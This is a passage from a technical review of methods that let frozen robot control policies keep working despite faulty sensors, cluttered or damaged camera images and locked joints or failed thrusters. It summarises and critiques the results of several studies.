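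Two models can agree closely on healthy data and still differ greatly on faulty data, possibly because a robot's sensors overlap. Suppose the lamp robot has two light sensors side by side on its left, A and B, and the policy uses only A. While both sensors work, they always give the same reading, so a surrogate that uses A and a surrogate that uses B will both predict the policy's commands perfectly. If A starts to read 0.3 too high, the policy's command to the right wheel rises by 0.3. The surrogate that uses A predicts this change and attributes it to A. The surrogate that uses B predicts no change, so it can't attribute the change to any sensor.

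Many of a walking robot's inputs overlap, such as a joint's position and the last command it received. In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) constructed an example with three closely correlated inputs and fitted four types of model, all with an R² of 0.729. The decision tree used only one of the inputs, while the random forest, which averages many trees, used all three, including one that played no part in generating the data.

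The other likely reason is that trees can't extrapolate. A tree's prediction stays flat beyond the range of its training data, where a faulty sensor's readings often fall. In the additive surrogate, a sensor's contribution keeps growing in proportion to its reading, so a large error produces a large score.

Ziegler and colleagues didn't test either explanation. They also caution that each surrogate flagged its own set of abnormal corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate how each one divides up credit. A more direct test would feed both surrogates the faulty readings and compare their predictions with the policy's actual commands. Whichever explanation is right, an engineer who wants to use a surrogate for diagnosis should test it on known faults, because a good score on healthy data is very weak evidence that it will diagnose faults well.

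### Two more robots, and the faults left out

The trees did better on two other simulated four-legged robots, Go1 and ANYmal C. The team fitted new surrogates for these robots and tested repairs for 11 faults in 352 episodes per robot. The table shows the number of episodes in which the robot walked.

| How the program chose the sensor to repair | Go1 | ANYmal C |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 197 | 162 |
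| Boosted-tree surrogate | 266 | 239 |
| Additive surrogate | 305 | 265 |
| Gradients of the policy | 319 | 283 |

Here the boosted trees clearly did better than no repair. Unlike the Go2 model, they predicted whole commands without a separate gait, but the result still shows that boosted trees can be useful for diagnosis.

The gradient method outperformed the additive surrogate on the Go1 and ANYmal C, the reverse of the result on the Go2. The additive surrogate identified only 6 of 13 faults on the Go1 and 8 of 13 on the ANYmal C. An engineer therefore has no clear reason to prefer a surrogate unless the policy's maker keeps its weights private.

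Repair did not help with faults in the front left foot's contact sensor. The Go2 walked in 76 of 96 episodes with these faults and no repair, in 71 with repair, and in 75 when healthy, so the faults had done no measurable harm. They are still hard for the method to handle, because it uses that sensor to time the stride, and every diagnosis and every phase-matched value depends on that timing.

All tests took place in simulation, with one faulty sensor at a time. Once the program chooses a sensor, it repairs only that one until the episode ends, so it cannot correct a wrong choice or handle a second fault.

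A real encoder fault might also be harder to repair. In many legged robots, the policy sends a target angle to a simple motor controller, which drives the joint until the encoder's reading matches the target. If the encoder reads 0.3 too high, the joint will stop 0.3 short of its target, even if the policy receives a perfectly repaired reading. This error affects the robot much like an actuator fault.

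Faults designed by somebody else would make a fairer test. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) provides a set of recorded failures for this purpose, covering seven simulated games and control tasks. Its faults alter the policy's actions, not its sensors, so they wouldn't suit this method without changes. The recordings include intermittent faults, which are harder to diagnose because the fault may be active or inactive at any step, and a program has to allow for both. An alarm that requires three quarters of the record to look abnormal would probably miss many of them.

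### Training a policy to manage without a sensor

Engineers who can train the policy themselves can instead hide sensors from it at random during training so that it learns to work without them. Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) did this for Cassie, a two-legged robot, in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*. Their policy receives a flag with each sensor's reading, 1 if the sensor is working and 0 if it is missing.

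Tests on the real robot disabled up to four encoders in its lower legs. An ordinary policy fell over when either shin encoder was disabled and its reading set to zero. The policy with masked training kept walking in every test, even with all four disabled.

It controlled speed less well. The robot had to cover 2.43 metres at 0.25 metres per second, which should take 9.7 seconds. It took 9.25 seconds without the left shin encoder and 7.65 seconds without any of the four, which is 27 per cent too fast. But the ordinary policy was nearly as fast with every sensor working, at 7.96 seconds. Each measured time is the average of only two trials. Masking added almost no time to the 70 hours of training.

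Peri and colleagues also tried repairing the input in simulation, with a network that estimated the missing reading from the robot's last ten states. The estimates were accurate for the first five to ten steps and then quickly got worse. The researchers suspect that the errors compound, because small ones push the robot into unfamiliar states, where the network makes larger ones. The phase-matched repair on the Go2 is less prone to this problem, because its replacement values are averages from healthy walking, and a stumbling robot can affect them only through the clock. However, those averages can't reflect anything unusual that the joint is doing.

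A policy trained with masked inputs can cope with a lot of missing data. In *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a four-legged robot that treats every number from every sensor as a separate item, so any of them can be absent. They scored it relative to a policy with perfect information from the simulator. Averaged over five kinds of terrain, it scored 0.97 with all its inputs, 0.95 with a quarter of them removed at random and 0.94 with half removed. The score fell more when the robot climbed stairs, from 0.95 to 0.87.

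Removing half the numbers at random is a fairly mild fault, however, because the policy receives the last 15 readings of each sensor and will usually still have several recent ones from every joint. Losing a joint's encoder completely did more damage, although performance dropped sharply only after several encoders were lost. Removing all the foot contact readings made little difference, which is consistent with contact faults being harmless on the Go2.

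Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, compared eight types of policy on four simulated robots whose sensors kept cutting out. A transformer, a network that can look back at any of its recent observations, had the highest median score on all four. They also proved a limit on how much reward such failures can cost on average:

average loss ≤ K × Σ (share of time a sensor is down × typical size of its reading)

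K is larger for policies whose actions change sharply when a reading changes. The proof assumes that a failed sensor reads zero, so it doesn't cover an encoder that reads 0.3 too high.

The outages in these tests were also very short, lasting little more than one step on average. Each sensor worked about 61 per cent of the time, but a group of sensors that went down had a 90 per cent chance of coming back at the next step. A policy that remembers the previous observation or two will handle such brief outages quite well. These results give little information about sensors that fail permanently.

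Robustness of this kind can make a policy worse when nothing is broken. With all sensors working, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues often got the best results from the simplest network, which has no memory. Leaving a sensor out altogether can also make a policy worse. In *Blind Dexterity* (2026), a real two-legged humanoid walked and recovered from pushes without an inertial sensor, which measures tilt and rotation, because its policy could infer enough from the joints. However, a policy that had the sensor was more robust.

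A more basic limitation is that masked training doesn't identify which sensor to mask. Peri and colleagues assume the robot already has this information, and Liu and colleagues conclude their policy needs an additional module to detect defective sensors. A dead encoder may be easy to notice, but one with an offset still returns believable numbers. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* describes a policy that adjusts its own weights at every step instead. In simulation, some versions recovered almost fully from a shifted sensor that had left the robot unable to move.

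Diagnosis from outside and masked training could also work together. A surrogate could identify the faulty sensor and set its flag to 0, and the policy could then walk as it had learned to without that sensor. This should work better than substituting an average value when the robot stumbles or the ground is uneven. The frozen policy on the Go2 had no such flag, so the program had to send it a plausible value instead.

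## Editing what the camera shows before the policy sees it

A program can repair a bad encoder reading and leave a robot's other sensors alone, but a policy that works from camera images can fail even when every pixel is accurate, because the picture contains things irrelevant to the task. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024), a robot arm had to put a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a doughnut reduced its success rate from 67 to about 27 per cent, although the arm could still have made the same movements.

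BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA") paints some of the clutter out of the image before the policy receives it. It works on a frozen vision-language-action model (VLA) without access to the weights, and it needs no surrogate because it runs its tests on the policy itself. The two VLAs in the study, Octo and OpenVLA, were leading open models in 2024, but newer ones have since overtaken them.

### Finding the clutter that matters

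BYOVLA works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images, receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples. It lists the objects and backgrounds that are irrelevant to the task.
2. A segmentation program finds the pixels that belong to each item on the list.
3. The program disturbs one region at a time, by blurring an object or adding noise to a background, and measures how much the policy's planned actions change.
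4. If the change reaches a threshold, an inpainting program removes the object and fills the gap with plausible background. A background region gets a random neutral colour instead, and the program tries new colours until the policy stops reacting to the region.

The measure in the third step, which Hancock and colleagues call visual sensitivity, is an average distance:

sensitivity = 1 / (K × T) × Σ √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

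Here T is the number of movements in a plan and K is the number of plans the program samples for each image. Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences between the gripper movements planned for the original image and for the disturbed one. The general formula can also include rotation and gripper opening, but the experiments used only position.

In an invented example, the policy plans four movements and the program samples one plan for each image. Blurring the orange changes the first movement by 1 mm sideways, 2 mm forwards and 2 mm downwards, a distance of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 mm. The other three movements change by 5, 2 and 2 mm, so the average over all four is 3 mm. This exceeds the 2 mm threshold for objects, so the program paints out the orange. If blurring the cup changes the plan by only 0.5 mm, the cup stays in the picture.

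To set the threshold, Hancock and colleagues first scored irrelevant objects in 60 scenes from a public set of robot recordings, and a quarter of the scores were above about 5 mm. After a few trials in their own kitchen, they lowered the threshold to 2 mm for objects and set it at 1 mm for backgrounds. They then ran the experiments in that same kitchen, so anyone using a different one would probably have to tune the threshold again.

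Octo's plans are also partly random, so two plans for the same image can differ. Because distances are never negative, sampling more plans doesn't cancel out these differences, and even a region that Octo ignores can have a sensitivity above zero.

### A clear result on Octo and a weaker one on OpenVLA

In 30 trials of each method with the added objects, BYOVLA brought Octo's success rate back to 67 per cent. That is a gain of about 12 successful trials, too large to attribute to chance. In a separate 15-trial test with the wall tiles changed to yellow, BYOVLA raised Octo's success rate by about 25 percentage points.

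Two simpler versions did not restore Octo's performance with the added objects. One skipped the sensitivity probe and painted out everything on GPT-4o's list. Hancock and colleagues illustrate a trial in which it erased the knife and cup as well as the three objects that BYOVLA removed, and the arm failed. They think the likely reason is that Octo had trained on kitchens with objects like these, so an image full of inpainted patches resembled its training data less than the cluttered image did. The other replaced the probe with GradCAM, which uses a network's internal gradients to estimate which parts of an image influence its output. GradCAM missed most of the objects that were affecting Octo.

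OpenVLA had to put an aubergine in a pot. It succeeded every time without distractions, but its success rate fell by 40 percentage points when the scene also held three silver lids, a bottle of olive oil, black pepper, grapes and a pink plate. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points, both with and without the probe, so the evidence that the probe helps comes only from Octo. With 15 trials per method, a gain of this size is only three or four extra successes, which could easily be due to chance.

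Segmenting the image, probing the regions and painting them out took about two seconds with Octo, which can otherwise choose 13 actions a second. The GPT-4o query, made once per episode, took up to three seconds more. The team normally ran the probe only on the first image and found no benefit from repeating it at every step. But the distractors in their kitchen stayed still. If people were moving things around, the robot would have to wait for new probes.

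### What a sensitivity probe can't detect

The probe measures how the policy reacts to a region, not whether the policy is failing. A 2 mm change in a plan may be harmless or even an improvement. BYOVLA has no failure alarm, so it also edits the image in episodes where the policy would have succeeded. It does nothing to correct the policy when it misses the carrot for a reason unrelated to clutter.

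It also depends heavily on GPT-4o's list. If the list leaves out a distracting object, that object stays in the picture. This often happened with the silver lids, and may be why OpenVLA did not fully recover. If the list wrongly includes the carrot, which the robot needs, the probe offers no protection. The policy will almost certainly react when the carrot is blurred, so the program will paint it out.

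Painting out an object in the arm's path could be worse, since the policy can't steer around something missing from its image. Hancock and colleagues avoided this case by choosing distractors that didn't affect the route. *IA-VLA* (2025) adds that inpainting can make an instruction impossible to interpret. If the bottle is painted out, for example, the policy can't tell which cup is "the cup next to the bottle".

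### From clutter to damaged images and moved cameras

Newer policies cope better with some visual changes. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies by changing a simulated scene partway through the task. One of the two best was π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. It lost 4.2 points to changes in lighting, decoration and clutter, but 23.1 points when the camera moved or its image became noisy.

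Clutter is still a serious problem when it resembles the target. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) surrounded a simulated spoon with 18 similar objects, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, put the spoon on a towel in only 43 per cent of episodes. Their image editor raised this to 77.5 per cent. It drops BYOVLA's probe and protects the target differently, by finding the pixels of the target and destination named in the instruction and subtracting them from the area to be painted out.

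This works only if the program can distinguish a spoon from a spatula. Song and colleagues therefore score each candidate by the confidence that it is the target minus the confidence that it is a distractor. A spatula that scores 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula gets −0.3, so a real spoon should score higher. Without this check and a related one, success fell to 65 per cent, partly because the program sometimes erased the real spoon.

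The same editor made the policies consistently worse at putting a carrot on a plate. Song and colleagues suspect that some clutter helps because the policies trained on busy scenes, and that inpainting can distort the picture. Both explanations resemble the one Hancock and colleagues gave for Octo's failures without the probe, and they suggest that dropping the probe hurts performance. The newer editor is faster, though, taking 4.9 seconds to start and then adding about a tenth of a second to each step. It saves time by painting one clean background and reusing it, but that background becomes out of date if somebody moves a distractor.

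*StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath et al., 2026) has the robot physically clear clutter before the policy starts. A vision-language model compares the policy's earlier attempts and identifies the sets of objects with which the policy succeeded most often. The robot then removes whatever doesn't belong to the largest such set in the scene. This method selects objects by their effect on success, which BYOVLA's probe doesn't measure, and the camera image still matches the real scene. It raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points on average over three real tasks, but added about 200 seconds to each attempt.

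Other editors repair damaged images. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of clean and damaged images, then used it to repair images before frozen policies received them. The table gives the success rates of π0.5 on ten simulated tasks.

| Image | Without restoration | With restoration |
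|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90% | 89% |
| Black square over the centre | 65% | 89% |
| Random noise | 87% | 79% |
| Black lines over a fifth of the image | 62% | 89% |
| Black lines over half the image | 2% | 87% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% |

The network had trained on recordings of the same ten tasks, so it could recover from the black square by filling the gap with whatever usually appears there. A filter can't recover information that the sensor never delivered, so the network would probably do much worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

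Restoration also made performance worse in some cases where the policy already worked without it. It hurt π0.5 under random noise, and it cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a smaller policy, from 43 to 33 per cent on undamaged images. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest running the restoration network only when a program detects damage, which would require adding a monitor, since their design has none.

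*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real robot. Its program chooses one of seven repair networks for each image. With motion blur, π0.5 completed 3 of 40 trials without repair and 35 with it. In a dimmed room with added noise, successes rose from 0 to 33. With clear images, the arm succeeded in all 40 trials with or without repair, perhaps because a tenth of the training images were undamaged and the program learned to leave such images almost unchanged. Repairing the images from both cameras took 1.3 milliseconds, about 1 per cent of the time π0.5 needs to plan. However, the blur was artificial and of a kind the networks had trained on.

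Fang and colleagues also measured which kinds of damage needed repair. On recorded images, the heaviest simulated rain, snow or haze changed the error in π0.5's planned joint angles by at most 8 per cent, while the heaviest blur raised it by 134 per cent.

A moved camera is more like the lamp robot's crossed cables, because most of the original picture is still recoverable. Park and Kim (2026), in *GS-VLA*, use a depth reading for each pixel to work out which point in the room it shows:

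point = camera position + depth × viewing direction of the pixel

The program then redraws all the points as they would look from the camera's old position. A small network corrects the result and fills the thin gaps left by surfaces the new camera can't see. With random camera shifts on the scale of a metre, the full method raised π0.5's success rate from 42.6 to 86.8 per cent on one set of simulated tasks, and from 9.3 to 72.1 per cent on a set of longer ones. Redrawing the points without the network reached only 56.5 and 22.9 per cent.

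The program has to know exactly where the camera was and where it is now. In a separate test on the longer tasks, errors of 5 centimetres in the camera's position and 5 degrees in its angle cut success from 65.4 to 41.6 per cent. The program also needs good depth readings. When Park and Kim replaced them with estimates from a general-purpose network, success on the first set dropped to 44.5 per cent, hardly better than no repair.

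### Learning from a wrong prediction

Each of these image repairs targets a kind of problem that its designers chose in advance. A model that predicts future camera images offers a more general signal, because a program can compare each prediction with the image that later arrives. The difference is a residual like the ones Isermann describes, but computed from images instead of a motor's voltage.

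*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes a way to find distractors from the predictions alone. Unfamiliar objects quickly become distorted in the predicted images. A vision-language model lists these objects, and an inpainting program removes them from the current image. The program later puts them back into the predictions so that the robot's plans still include them.

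Two methods from 2026 use prediction errors to change the policy itself. In *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce T3VF and test it on Mantis, a VLA that predicts the image four steps ahead and bases its action on that prediction. Once T3VF has four pairs of predicted and real images, it adjusts the policy slightly to reduce the average error between them. It changes only the query tokens, a small set of learned numbers that enter the network along with the image and the instruction.

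A large error doesn't always mean the prediction was bad. Mantis may have predicted correctly where the arm should go, and then chosen an action that took it somewhere else. Training on that error would teach the policy to expect its own mistakes. T3VF therefore samples five possible actions at each step and measures how much they vary:

variance = 1/5 × Σ (distance of each action from their average)²

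It learns from a step only if the variance of the five actions is among the lowest 30 per cent of the last ten steps. When the five actions agree, a large error is more likely to come from the prediction. This is a reasonable guess, but a policy can consistently choose the wrong action.

In simulated tests where the robot started from an altered position, Mantis succeeded in 29.0 per cent of episodes. The rate was 29.8 per cent with learning from every step, 28.6 with a fixed limit on the variance, and 31.8 with the moving limit. Over seven kinds of change, T3VF raised the average success of a version of Mantis already trained on such changes from 49.3 to 52.1 per cent, and made episodes about 1.3 times as long. A version without that training succeeded less often to begin with, and T3VF raised its average only from 39.8 to 40.3 per cent.

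Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, added a stronger safeguard by testing each change before the robot uses it. Their policy predicts a compressed description of the image eight steps ahead, and only its latent prompts, which play a similar role to Mantis's query tokens, can change. The procedure is:

1. A sudden shift in the policy's attention, such as one when the gripper closes on an object, triggers a proposed change.
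2. The program makes the change to a copy of the prompts, while the old prompts keep controlling the robot.
3. The program compares the two sets of prompts on the next four predictions.
4. The copy replaces the original only if its average error is lower in the parts of the image that had the policy's attention, its overall error is no higher, and it does better in those parts on at least three of the four predictions. Otherwise the program deletes it.

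Only 19.4 per cent of the proposals passed the test. With a single prompt, the policy succeeded in 67.5 per cent of simulated episodes without adaptation, 67.3 per cent when the program accepted every proposal, and 69.0 per cent when it accepted only those that passed the test. The test therefore seems to matter, although these differences are small. Adaptation raised the success rate of the full system, which mixes several prompts, from 70.7 to 71.2 per cent. Ji and colleagues report a gain of 3.2 points over an earlier kind of adaptation, but the full system was already 2.7 points ahead before it adapted. On a second simulated robot, it gained 0.3 points, and one variant got worse.

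The test is also limited because the old prompts control the robot throughout. It can show that the new prompts lead to better predictions, but not that they would lead to better choices of action.

The same approach can use other senses. Tan, Wang and colleagues (*M2AdaptVLA*, 2026) adapt a policy using errors in its forecasts of contact forces, for instance after someone raises the board the robot is pressing.

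### Changing the input or changing the policy

The image editors often recovered tens of points. On average, T3VF gained 2.8 points and VANE's adaptation gained less than two, though T3VF gained 4.8 when the camera had moved. The comparison favours the editors because they had much more information about the problem. For example, Park and Kim's program receives the camera's old and new positions, whereas T3VF has only the images and its own predictions. If nobody knows what has changed, a small general improvement may be all that is possible.

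An editor is also easier to reuse. Park and Kim trained one network and used it with four policies. Changes to a policy can interfere with one another. When Ji and colleagues adapted a single prompt to four tasks, average success fell from 64.1 to 63.3 per cent. Using a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1 per cent.

Engineers who can retrain the policy have other options. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that also trains the policy to ignore irrelevant visual changes. With eight distractors, OpenVLA succeeded in 72 per cent of episodes after this training, against 56 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. π0.5 succeeded in only 33 per cent, against 21 per cent. *IA-VLA* combines retraining with image editing by editing the images both during training and in use. Because the policy learns from edited images, the edits can be much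 larger than is safe with BYOVLA.

Some failures occur even when the camera image needs no correction. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 lost 24.2 points when the target or its destination moved during the task, slightly more than it lost to camera changes and noise. The camera showed the new position correctly, but the policy failed to adjust.

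## Correcting the action when a motor or joint fails

A robot can also fail because a motor doesn't carry out the policy's command, even if the camera image is accurate and the command is right. As with the lamp robot's worn motor, every sensor reading may be correct, and the fault is visible only by comparing commands with results. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) models a similar fault in heavy wheeled robots, where a stuck valve stops responding to commands.

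To infer such a fault, a program needs a record of recent commands and what followed. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, use a simple one. Their robot hand has 16 joints and turns a cube with its fingers. At each step, the program calculates for every joint

mismatch = commanded angle − measured angle

A single large mismatch between a joint's commanded and measured positions is weak evidence of a fault, because a healthy joint also takes time to reach a new target. How the mismatch changes over time is more informative. If a joint locks, the mismatch grows for as long as the policy keeps commanding movement in one direction, while a constant error in the command leaves a constant mismatch. An encoder with a constant error may leave no mismatch, because the motor controller uses the same false reading.

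Deng and colleagues froze a trained policy and added a residual action based on this record. Across six kinds of simulated fault, the correction raised success from 87.7 to 91.3 per cent. It also raised success from 97.5 to 99.1 per cent with no fault, so part of the gain comes from a generally better policy. This was also true in their tests on a real hand, where software altered the commands to imitate faults. The cube turned faster with the correction than without it, both before and after the fault. The fault slowed it by 13 per cent with the correction and 17 per cent without.

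### Knowing which joint has locked

Using the other joints to compensate for a locked one did not improve success in a test by Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), reported in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*. On a simulated arm with seven joints, the frozen VLA π0.5 succeeded in 96.6 per cent of episodes when the arm was healthy and 48.4 per cent when one joint was locked. The researchers then told a standard geometric program which joint had locked, and it calculated how the others could bring the gripper closest to where π0.5 had directed it. Success fell slightly, to 46.8 per cent.

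They attribute this to small errors that build up. Each step leaves the gripper slightly off course and the arm in a slightly unusual posture, until the policy is in a situation unlike any in its training. In another test, they locked a joint for a while and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even though the arm was working normally again.

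Jo and colleagues' method, J-PARC, adds a learned correction to the gripper's movements and raised the success rate with a locked joint to 55.2 per cent. Training it required labels for the faulty joint and recordings of a healthy arm doing the same task from the same starting position. When a real arm with a locked joint had to move a bowl, the uncorrected policy failed every trial, while the corrected policy succeeded in most.

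Some faults cannot be corrected with the actuators that still work. *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy* (2013) states that if no setting of the remaining actuators produces the desired result, no fault-tolerant controller can produce it either. In Jo and colleagues' tests, no method succeeded with joint 1 locked, which does most of the raising and lowering of the arm.

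### Estimating what each joint can still do

In October 2026, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026), in *CAPABLE*, described a correction that needs neither fault labels nor healthy recordings. Instead of naming the fault, their program estimates how much of a commanded movement each joint still delivers. It runs alongside a frozen VLA, a version of OpenVLA, on the same type of seven-jointed arm:

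1. Every eight steps, the VLA plans the next eight actions. Each action has six numbers for moving and turning the gripper and one for opening or closing it.
2. For each joint, the program keeps a record of the last 16 steps. It includes the joint's angle and speed, how far it turned, the VLA's command, the executed command and the gripper's actual movement. It also includes the joint's column of the Jacobian, a table that converts small joint movements into gripper movements for the arm's current posture.
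3. A network condenses each joint's record into 32 numbers, using the same weights for all seven joints.
4. Another network combines the seven summaries with the arm's current posture into a code of 64 numbers, z, which represents what the arm can still do.
5. The residual policy uses z and the robot's current state to choose six numbers, u, each between −1 and 1.

The arm then executes

action = clip(VLA action + 0.1 × u, −1, 1)

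where "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −1 to 1. The command to open or close the gripper passes through unchanged.

Suppose the VLA commands a movement of (0.40, −0.20, 0.95) along three axes, with no rotation, and the residual policy outputs (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) for those axes. The corrections are 0.08, −0.05 and 0.10, so the first two commands become 0.48 and −0.25. The third would be 1.05, but the program caps it at 1.

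A residual of 0.1 was far too small to compensate for the lamp robot's worn motor. The arm's commands, however, are small relative movements, so corrections in the same direction add up. Eight of them can shift the gripper by up to 0.8 of a full-sized command before the VLA plans again from a new image. The arm also has seven joints for six kinds of gripper motion, so it usually has one more than it needs.

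The program learns the code by predicting movement. During training it minimises

loss = joint error + gripper error + 0.25 × inconsistency

The first two terms measure the networks' errors in predicting how the joints and the gripper move. The third uses the Jacobian to convert the predicted joint movements into a gripper movement and compares this with the gripper's actual movement. If a joint has locked, its record contains commands followed by no movement, and the networks can predict well only if the code reflects this. The residual policy learns separately by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task.

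### Locking a joint that never locked in training

Khoshnazar and colleagues trained the correction with joints 0, 4, 5 and 6 locked, one at a time, and kept joint 2 for the test. The network in step 3 treats all joints alike, so it might detect a locked joint 2 from what it learned on the others. The table gives success rates on 28 simulated tasks.

| Correction | Healthy arm | Joints locked in training | Joint 2 locked |
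|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Geometric redistribution | 81.6% | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| One network for the whole arm's record | 88.1% | 73.8% | 41.9% |
| CAPABLE | 90.8% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

CAPABLE's success rate on joint 2 was 17.4 points higher than that of a single network for the whole arm. The two had almost the same number of parameters and the same training, so the gap comes from processing each joint's record with shared weights. The mix of training episodes mattered nearly as much. When the researchers trained CAPABLE with more healthy episodes and fewer faulty ones, its success on joint 2 dropped to 46.4 per cent.

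The 28 tasks are a favourable selection from an original 40. The researchers dropped tasks that the VLA did not perform reliably with a healthy arm, and tasks where none of the training faults left a realistic chance of improvement. However, they did not use joint 2 to choose tasks, and with that joint locked the VLA failed every attempt at 16 of the 28.

Khoshnazar and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight tasks, holding out each of joints 0 to 5 in turn. With the held-out joint locked, CAPABLE's success rate ranged from 48.2 per cent for joint 5 to 88.1 per cent for joint 4, and it beat the single network every time. Its success rate of 56.2 per cent for joint 1 is hard to reconcile with the zero in Jo and colleagues' results. CAPABLE can turn the gripper as well as move it, which J-PARC can't, and the eight tasks may have been easier. The difference remains unexplained because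 Khoshnazar and colleagues left J-PARC out of their comparison, as it had no public code and had not passed peer review.

They also gave joint 2 five kinds of fault that were absent from training.

| Fault in joint 2 | No correction | One network for the whole arm | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra damping | 45.8% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| Extra friction | 40.6% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| Lock partway through the task | 50.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
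| Partial loss of power | 44.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Restricted range | 32.7% | 54.7% | 48.2% |

CAPABLE helped with all five, but it had no advantage over the single network on the last two. A joint with a restricted range moves normally until it reaches its new limit, so a record of its last 16 steps may show no sign of the fault until then.

On a real arm, CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the single network in 13. With joint 2 locked, CAPABLE succeeded in 7 of 10 and the single network in 4. The researchers trained both in a simulated copy of the workspace and used software to hold the joint still. They did not test the uncorrected VLA on the real arm, so the results compare CAPABLE only with another learned correction and don't measure how much either correction helps.

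### Training the policy to expect faults

Engineers who train their own policy can build the fault handling into it. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Go2, a four-legged robot, with an arm on its back. The arm makes a failed leg more dangerous because the robot tilts its body to extend its reach. If its front left leg is failing and it leans in that direction to reach an object, it will probably fall.

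The fault estimator is a network that takes the last five observations of the legs and outputs the estimated probability that each of the 12 leg joints is faulty. The simulator provides the correct answers during training. The leg policy uses these probabilities to adjust the gait, and another module uses them to change the tilt that the arm policy requests. In one test with a weakened front left calf motor, this module reduced that leg's share of the load from 30 to 20 per cent.

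In a demonstration with a new fault every second, the estimator identified the faulty joint within about 0.05 seconds, or two to three control steps. Ziegler and colleagues' program took more than five seconds to raise an alarm about a sensor, but it monitored a finished policy from outside and had no labelled faults to learn from.

In Zhong and colleagues' simulations of one leg motor losing all power, the robot stayed up in 80.8 per cent of trials with the full system and 52.5 per cent when the leg policy didn't receive the fault estimate. The tilt module still received the true fault in the second case, so the difference comes from the gait alone.

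The real robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on tables of three heights. It succeeded in 53 of 60 trials with a weakened motor, 47 of 60 with a dead motor and 39 of 60 with a locked joint. It fell in 10 of the locked-joint trials. According to the main text, training included no locked joints, but the appendix states only that training "primarily" used weakened motors. The robot had one fault at a time, and all the reported hardware trials used the estimator.

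### Giving the fault only to the critic

A policy can also learn to cope with faults without ever receiving an estimate of them. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, trained such a policy, called RAFT, for a simulated floating platform with eight thrusters. The platform has to reach a point and stay within 5 centimetres of it for 50 steps. Each thruster follows

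thrust = s × command + d

A healthy thruster has s = 1 and d = 0. A weakened one has a smaller s, a dead one has s = 0, and one that is stuck open has d above 0, so it pushes even when the command is zero.

The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses the commands and a critic that predicts how much reward the robot will earn from its current state. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. Only the actor runs on the finished robot, so the critic can use information the robot won't have. In RAFT, the critic receives s and d for every thruster.

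Suppose a platform typically receives a reward of 100 when healthy and 40 with four failed thrusters. In one episode with four failures, the actor performs well and receives 60. A critic without the fault information might predict 80, and training would then discourage the actor's actions. A critic with that information predicts 40, so training encourages them. The uninformed critic's errors average out over many episodes, but they make learning much noisier.

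| Policy | Success with four failed thrusters |
|---|---|
| Never trained on faults | 4.8% |
| Trained on faults, with memory and an uninformed critic | at most 4.0% |
| Informed critic, no memory | 66.4% |
| RAFT: informed critic and memory | 70.2% |
| Actor receives the true faults | 82.4% |

The result for the policy without memory is the most surprising, because that policy receives only the platform's current position and motion relative to the goal. It can't compare past commands with their effects, so it can't diagnose the fault. Presumably it has learned to push back whenever the platform drifts, which works tolerably whichever thrusters have failed. Compensating for an actuator fault therefore doesn't always require diagnosing it. A diagnosis would still help with the hardest faults. With four dead thrusters, RAFT succeeded in 52.2 per cent of episodes, while an actor that received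 the true faults succeeded in 80.1 per cent.

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez conclude that the informed critic is the main cause of the improvement. This is likely, but their evidence doesn't isolate the critic's effect. They compare the memoryless policy with one that never trained on faults, so the two differ in both critic and fault training. The policies that trained on faults with an uninformed critic did no better than one that never trained on faults, and their results varied widely between runs, so their training may have gone badly.

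### The price of a diagnosis that a person can read

RAFT does not show a mechanic which thruster to replace. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez therefore built a version with a network that estimates s and d for each thruster from the last 32 observations and passes the estimates to the actor. With four failures, this version's success rate was about 59 per cent, 11 points below RAFT's.

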